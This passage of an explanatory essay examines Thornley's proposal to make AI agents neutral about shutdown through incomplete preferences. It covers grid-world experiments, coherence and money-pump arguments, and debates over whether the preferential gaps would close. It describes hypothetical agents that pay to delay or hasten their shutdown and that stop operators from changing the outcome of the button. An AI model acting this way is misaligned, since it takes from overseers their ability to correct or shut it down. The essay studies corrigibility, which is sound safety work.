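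The proof assumes that the agent sometimes gets the free choice. Yet the same paper argues that a competent agent in the real world never chooses between fixed lengths of life, because it always gives every length at least some tiny probability. If it gave a length no probability, no evidence could change its mind. A deployed agent therefore never gets the free choice, and the proof doesn't show that it wastes anything by giving something up to affect its shutdown. That leaves the argument from training, and the plausible but weaker argument that it would be odd to treat lengths as interchangeable in one setting and give something up to change them in another.

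### Training agents to vary their choices

Thornley and colleagues also tested the reward for variety on simple agents. Each agent moved around a small grid containing coins worth 1, 2 and 3. A run lasted four steps, or eight if the agent reached a button that delayed shutdown. The agent had time to collect the 2-coin in a short run and the 3-coin in a long one.

The researchers grouped the runs into series of 64 and kept the agent from telling one run in a series from another, so it could not alternate between lengths. To set the reward, they divided each coin's value by the most the agent could have collected in a run of the same length, then multiplied the result by a factor that fell each time the agent repeated a length. If an agent had chosen the long run four times out of four, coins in another long run would earn 81% of the usual reward, and coins in a short run 123%. The researchers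 prove that an agent that maximises this reward chooses each length equally often and collects as much as it can in the time it has.

They trained ten agents this way and ten with an ordinary reward for collecting coins, for 131,072 runs each. They scored neutrality from 0, for an agent that always picks the same run length, to 1, for one that picks each length half the time. The ordinary agents averaged 0.20, roughly the score of an agent that chooses the long run 97% of the time. The agents rewarded for variety averaged 0.99. The researchers also measured the share of coins the agents collected out of those available at the length they had chosen, with later coins counting for less. The ordinary agents scored 0.94 and the agents rewarded for variety 0.90, and both groups learned at about the same speed. By design, this measure excludes what an agent loses by choosing a short run, which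 is the part of the safety tax that worries Thorstad.

Dividing by the most the agent could collect made the best short run and the best long run equally rewarding, which trainers may not be able to arrange outside a grid. In a second experiment, the researchers dropped this step and gave one length a coin worth between a hundredth and a hundred times as much as the other's. Neutrality stayed above 0.5 when the coin was worth between a tenth and ten times as much, but an agent can score 0.5 while choosing one length 89% of the time. The researchers reply that an agent whose choices are uneven would still be foolish to give anything up to make them more uneven, and that a steeper penalty for repetition would make the choices more even.

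These results show that the reward can produce random choice between lengths, but they are weaker evidence of preferential gaps. In one grid, agents reliably took a 2-coin over a 1-coin when both runs were long, and chose at random between a long run with the 2-coin and a short run with a 1-coin. In another grid, agents chose at random between a long run and a short run, each with a 1-coin. Together these choices fit the pattern of a preferential gap, but the researchers trained separate agents for each grid, so no single agent showed the whole pattern. They expect one agent trained on several grids would show it.

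The experiments also didn't test whether an agent that varies its choices will refuse to give anything up to change the odds. The researchers propose to test whether agents built on language models follow ILPACS, and how agents trained in predictable grids behave when a button delays shutdown only some of the time. A grid could also include something like the man beside the prompt, who might interfere after the agent had started on a plan.

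For more capable agents, Thornley suggests training on prompts such as "Delay shutdown by 10 timesteps? Yes or no." A commenter, martinkunev, objected that the agent might learn only how to answer questions containing the word "shutdown", and nothing about the switch that turns it off. Thornley answered that the prompts were just quick examples, and that trainers should use as wide a range as possible of actions that affect shutdown. The trainers would then have to recognise those actions, including indirect ones such as making a user reluctant to press the button. Thornley distrusts training an aversion to tampering because of much the same difficulty, but he thinks it is less severe here because the agent only has to learn to ignore how long it will run.

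## What the dispute does to coherence arguments

Training an agent to have preferential gaps would achieve little if the agent later closed them. Many people in AI safety expect the agent to do so, because they think an agent with incomplete preferences will keep losing things it values until it changes.

### The missing theorem

The coherence argument starts from theorems said to imply that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless it is an expected utility maximiser. A dominated strategy is worse than an available alternative in some respect the agent cares about and better in none. The second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that these agents will be expected utility maximisers and so will have complete preferences. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, describes a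 line of thought that uses such arguments to predict that advanced AI will consistently do whatever makes certain favoured outcomes more likely. Such an agent usually has a reason to avoid shutdown.

Writing as EJT, Thornley replied that there are no such theorems. According to the best-known candidate, the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem, an agent is an expected utility maximiser if and only if its preferences satisfy Completeness, Transitivity and two further axioms. The theorem is not about dominated strategies. Dutch book arguments concern guaranteed losses, but they constrain beliefs, not preferences. The Complete Class Theorem comes closest because it connects avoiding dominated strategies with maximising expected utility, but it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete and transitive.

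Oliver Habryka, who helps run LessWrong, thought this was mostly a dispute about words. He wrote that one might as well say there are no impossibility theorems about voting, because the assumptions of Arrow's theorem don't always hold. Thornley answered that people could use the term "coherence theorem" however they liked, but the premise would still be false. He seems right, and the omission matters because the argument is supposed to establish Completeness, among other things.

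Without a theorem, the coherence argument has to rely on money pumps, which need assumptions about how agents choose. In a 2022 book, the philosopher Johan Gustafsson gives a money pump for each of the four axioms, but he assumes Completeness in all his arguments for the other three.

### Paying to go round in a circle

Lucius Bushnaq's black-box objection seems to make money pumps unnecessary. If we can always describe an agent's behaviour as maximising something, its preferences are already complete. Thornley asks what such a critic would predict about an agent that pays to trade vanilla ice cream for strawberry, strawberry for chocolate, and chocolate for vanilla.

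Suppose each trade costs a penny. If the agent's preferences are between flavours, it has paid three pence to end up where it started, and a capable agent should stop doing this. If its preferences are between sequences of trades, it may have got exactly what it wanted, like someone who pays for a ride on a carousel. The behaviour is the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the agent will change until we specify which kind of preference it has.

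If the critic leaves the objects of preference open, she can call any agent coherent, including this one, but then she has no reason to expect any agent to change its behaviour. If she fixes them, she can make predictions, but she may also find preferential gaps, even without examining the agent's internal workings.

Grace also denies that an agent is coherent just because an observer can make sense of what it does. In her essay, published by the research group AI Impacts, she argues that coherence arguments constrain behaviour in combination with preferences and beliefs. Bushnaq would reject this if it means looking for preferences inside the agent. Thornley's dilemma is harder for him to reject, because it requires only that he specify which outcomes he means.

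The dilemma limits what critics such as Harms can predict from the claim that an agent's pattern of choices is its preferences, but it doesn't refute that claim. It also doesn't show that gaps will last. A critic can treat trajectories as the objects of preference, grant that the agent has gaps between them, and argue that the gaps will leave the agent worse off.

### The money pump for Completeness

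The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested the standard example in 1997. An agent has A and can swap it for B. If it does, it can then swap B for A-, a slightly worse version of A. The agent has a preferential gap between A and B and another between B and A-, so it might make both swaps. Even if it knew from the start which trades it would be offered, it could end up with A- when it could have kept A. If A is L2, B is S and A- is L1, the money-making agent ends up with a dollar less than it could have had.

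But the agent's preferences don't compel it to make either swap, and it can avoid the loss by following the rule Steiner discussed, which is never to choose an option worse than one it has already turned down. The agent doesn't prefer A- to B, so it can follow this rule without giving up an option it prefers.

Thornley proves that the rule never makes an agent act against its preferences, provided that those preferences are transitive and that the agent knows which trades are coming and can predict its own later choices. Suppose the agent has turned down A and must now choose between B and C. It wouldn't have turned down A if both were worse. If B is worse than A, the rule requires C. This would conflict with the agent's preferences only if it preferred B to C. But then, by transitivity, it would also prefer A to C, so both options would be worse than A, which has already been ruled out.

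A commenter on Thornley's post found a case in which the original rule was foolish. Suppose you turn down $5 for a lottery ticket that will probably pay $20. The ticket loses, and someone offers you $4 for it as a souvenir. Under the rule, you would have to refuse, because $4 is worse than the $5 you turned down. Thornley agreed and limited the rule to cases in which no uncertainty has been resolved since the earlier choice.

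John Wentworth had earlier suggested that an agent trade only for something it strictly prefers to what it has. This policy also stops the agent from ending up with A-. But if the second trade offers A+, an improved version of A, the agent will miss the improvement because it will never swap A for B. Thornley's rule lets it make both swaps.

### Yudkowsky's rock

Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose writing did much to popularise coherence arguments, thought he could supply the missing theorem in a comment, writing "Cool, I'll complete it for you then." If an agent prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, he will charge it a penny for each trade around the cycle. If it can't compare two goods, he will swap them in whichever direction helps him complete a cycle, and he doesn't expect the agent to object, since it has no preference. He concludes that these arguments for Transitivity and Completeness, combined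 with the Complete Class Theorem, give a coherence theorem.

Thornley replied that an agent with gaps can object, because it can follow the rule. He added that the circular trades rule out only cycles, whereas Transitivity also rules out an agent that prefers A to B and B to C but has a gap between A and C. Another commenter suggested exploiting this agent by letting it pick C over A, then selling it B for a penny and A for another penny. Thornley answered that an agent that foresaw the trades would realise it was choosing between A and A minus two pence, and would take A at the start.

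He then conceded that advanced agents may not know in advance which trades they will face, so perhaps they will come to have transitive preferences. His proof about the rule also assumes that agents know this. But an agent with complete preferences can also lose out when it wrongly predicts its trades. It might give up A because it expects a choice between A- and A+, then find that it must choose between A- and something even worse. Thornley attributes this loss to the agent's mistaken beliefs.

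Yudkowsky also compared Thornley's argument to pointing at a rock. He said the Complete Class Theorem doesn't apply to a rock, because a rock has no preferences, but that this shows nothing about powerful agents. He wanted a concrete example of something that steers the future, doesn't maximise expected utility and isn't dominated. Thornley said a rock was the wrong comparison, because we can represent it as indifferent between everything and so as having complete preferences. His own example, which was hardly more concrete, was an agent "as powerful and future-steering as you like" with preferential gaps between A and B and between A- and B.

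The money-making agent, which has preferential gaps between S and the two long trajectories, is a better answer. If it swaps L2 for S and someone then offers it L1, it keeps S. No single ranking of the three trajectories explains all its choices, but it never ends up with anything worse than an option it turned down.

Someone in the thread objected that an agent is also dominated if it passes up free money. A POST agent looks like it does this when it chooses a short life that earns $1 over a long one that earns $1 million, as it sometimes will. But the short life isn't worse by the agent's own preferences, so the agent has no reason to change. Its developers may well think the short life is worse, which is the safety tax that Thorstad complains about, and this gives them a reason not to build such agents.

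### What the agent declined on Sunday

Gustafsson argues against the rule by assuming Decision-Tree Separability, the principle that the rationality of a choice depends only on what the agent can still reach. On this principle, once A is gone, it can't be irrational to take A- over B. But swapping A for B and then B for A- is irrational as a whole, so he concludes that the first swap must be the mistake. From this he derives a general requirement to avoid such situations, which he uses to construct a money pump in which an agent must accept a loss because of its gaps.

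Harms shows how odd it is to give up the principle. On Monday an agent has A and can swap it for B, and on Tuesday it can swap B for A+. If on Sunday it declined B+, an improved version of B, it must now avoid B and end up with A+. If on Sunday it instead declined a route to A++, which is better than A+, it must avoid both A and A+ and end up with B. The Monday and Tuesday options are the same in both cases, but the agent has to do opposite things because of offers that have expired. Harms asks what the agent should do if it isn't sure what happened on Sunday.

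Harms described this as something like giving up independence from unused alternatives. Thornley replied that three principles are involved and that his agents violate only Decision-Tree Separability. They can still satisfy the Independence axiom of von Neumann and Morgenstern, on which a preference between two lotteries doesn't change when each is mixed with the same chance of a third. They can also satisfy Option-Set Independence, on which a preference between two options doesn't depend on which other options are available. He thinks it might be hard to train agents that keep violating either of those, but he sees no such difficulty with Decision-Tree Separability. Harms accepted that he had conflated two of the principles.

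Thornley admits that the behaviour may be weird. It resembles a homeowner rejecting $290,000 for her house because she turned down $300,000 last month. She may be making a mistake, since she might prefer $290,000 to the house. The agent with gaps isn't making that mistake, because it keeps B only when it doesn't prefer the alternative. Gustafsson is also asking what rationality requires, whereas the coherence argument is supposed to predict what advanced agents will do. To do that, it would have to show that they will ignore the options they have turned down, and an agent with gaps has a good reason not to. Harms's question about memory is harder to dismiss, because an agent that forgets the first swap can still end up with A-.

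### Do the gaps fill in?

A commenter asked whether an agent that follows the rule has complete preferences whenever it faces a decision for the second time. It doesn't, because choosing A over B commits it only to refusing things worse than B. But each refusal rules out some later choices, which could include choices about shutdown. Suppose the money-making agent turns down L2 and must then choose between L1 and S. The rule forbids L1, so the agent now has a reason to get itself shut down and will take S even if that costs it ten cents.

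In *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, Petersen (2023) calls this kind of narrowing "trammelling" and tries to show that it is limited. He applies a version of Thornley's rule to whole plans. The agent may follow any plan its preferences allow, unless that plan was worse at an earlier stage than another plan they allow. He proves that an agent following this rule and reasoning backwards from its final decision never accepts a sure loss or misses a sure gain, even under uncertainty.

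Petersen and Eric Chen, his co-author on this point, argue that no trammelling occurs if the agent knows what decisions lie ahead. They imagine a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water, each five metres away in a different direction. Once the mule starts walking, we can predict where it will end up, but it had no preference when it set off. In the same way, the agent that turned down L2 and now insists on S was choosing between L2 and S all along.

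This argument doesn't work if the agent discovers options it had never considered. Petersen proves that for such an agent, when there are no chance events, trammelling occurs only if the new decisions bring new outcomes, and that even then trammelling has a limit. He sorts outcomes into classes, so that the agent can compare any two outcomes in the same class but none in different classes. However many choices the agent faces, it can still choose arbitrarily among at least as many outcomes as there are classes. For a POST agent, each length of life is a class, so it can still choose arbitrarily between the best short life and the best long life, though perhaps not between a good short life and a mediocre long one.

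Wentworth objected that an agent that picks a plan at the start and sticks to it has merely done all its trammelling at once. It might settle on a plan in which someone presses the button, or one in which nobody does, and then stop its operators from changing the outcome. Petersen replied that the initial choice matters because it shows that the agent doesn't mind shifting probability between the two outcomes, and that Thornley's other conditions are meant to stop it from manipulating the button. Petersen had not yet worked out how his rule would combine with those conditions.

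### A bargain between a short life and a long one

Petersen was responding to Wentworth and David Lorell, who had argued in *Why Not Subagents?* that agents with incomplete preferences play dominated strategies. They treat such an agent as a committee of subagents, each with complete preferences. In the shutdown case, one subagent always prefers that someone presses the button and the other that nobody does. If each can veto any change, the committee does not interfere with the button. Wentworth worries that the subagents will make a deal.

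Suppose an agent will face one of two situations, with equal odds. In one, it is heading for a short life that earns $1 but could switch to a long life that earns $10. In the other, it is heading for a long life that earns $1 but could switch to a short life that earns $10. Whether it always switches or never does, it has an even chance of a short or a long life, but it earns $10 if it always switches and $1 if it never does. Both members of the committee are better off with switching, so they will agree to it in advance, even if each switch costs a dollar.

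Petersen doubted that such deals were possible, because he had proved that no other plan could predictably make his agent better off by its own preferences. A commenter answered that this might be true only because the agent was already carrying out the deal. The commenter is right in the example, where an agent that follows Petersen's rule will reject the plan of never switching because always switching is better for both lengths of life.

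The agent's preferences remain incomplete after the deal. Given a free choice between a short life and a long one that each earn $10, it can still pick either, even if one of them earned $11 instead. But it will now pay to prolong its life in one situation and to shorten it in the other, which the gaps were supposed to prevent. Neutrality+, at least in the rough form given earlier, seems to recommend the deal too, because it compares what the agent earns at each length and ignores the odds. The agent has to foresee both situations and stick to its plan when one of them arises, and such matched opportunities may be rare. Still, Thornley needs a reason other than incomplete preferences to think that a capable agent won't find them.

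### A fixed tie-breaker

One commenter on EJT's post pointed out an easier way to remove the gaps. We can give the agent a new, complete ranking that agrees with the old one and settles every comparison the old one left open. The agent would then no longer need to remember what it had turned down.

But S has to go somewhere in the new ranking, so the argument from Completeness applies again. For example, if the money-making agent values S at $1.50, it will pay up to 50 cents to move from L1 to S, or from S to L2.

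A simpler tie-breaker, on which the agent always picks the longer life when it has a gap between two options, is worse. The agent will choose L2 over S, but also L2 minus ten cents, and even L2 minus its entire earnings, because a POST agent's gaps survive any souring and so the tie-breaker decides every comparison. The unlimited gaps meant to make the agent neutral would then make it give up any amount of money to stay on. A POST agent must therefore keep varying its choices between lengths.

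Whether agents will adopt tie-breakers is a separate question. They wouldn't need one to avoid money pumps, since the rule already prevents those. The same commenter suspected that expected utility maximisers are a simple and natural kind of agent, and that anyone trying to build the most powerful agent possible, without understanding it very well, would end up with something close to one. Thornley said this could well be right. He meant to deny only that an agent that starts with gaps is likely to lose them because of coherence arguments. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* is similarly cautious, and treats coherence as a pressure on agents that may often be too weak to matter.

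Developers could also accidentally close the gaps by training agents to choose consistently. Suppose they offer the money-making agent each pair of options once and penalise it if its three choices form a cycle. It will choose L1 over S half the time, S over L2 half the time, and L2 over L1 every time, so if its choices are independent it will produce a cycle in a quarter of the trials. An agent that is indifferent between S and L1 will never produce one, because it always takes L2 over S. The penalty would therefore train away the gap. Developers could avoid this by repeating each choice and counting only the ones the agent makes reliably. The agent's only preference would then be for L2 over L1, so there would be no cycle to penalise.
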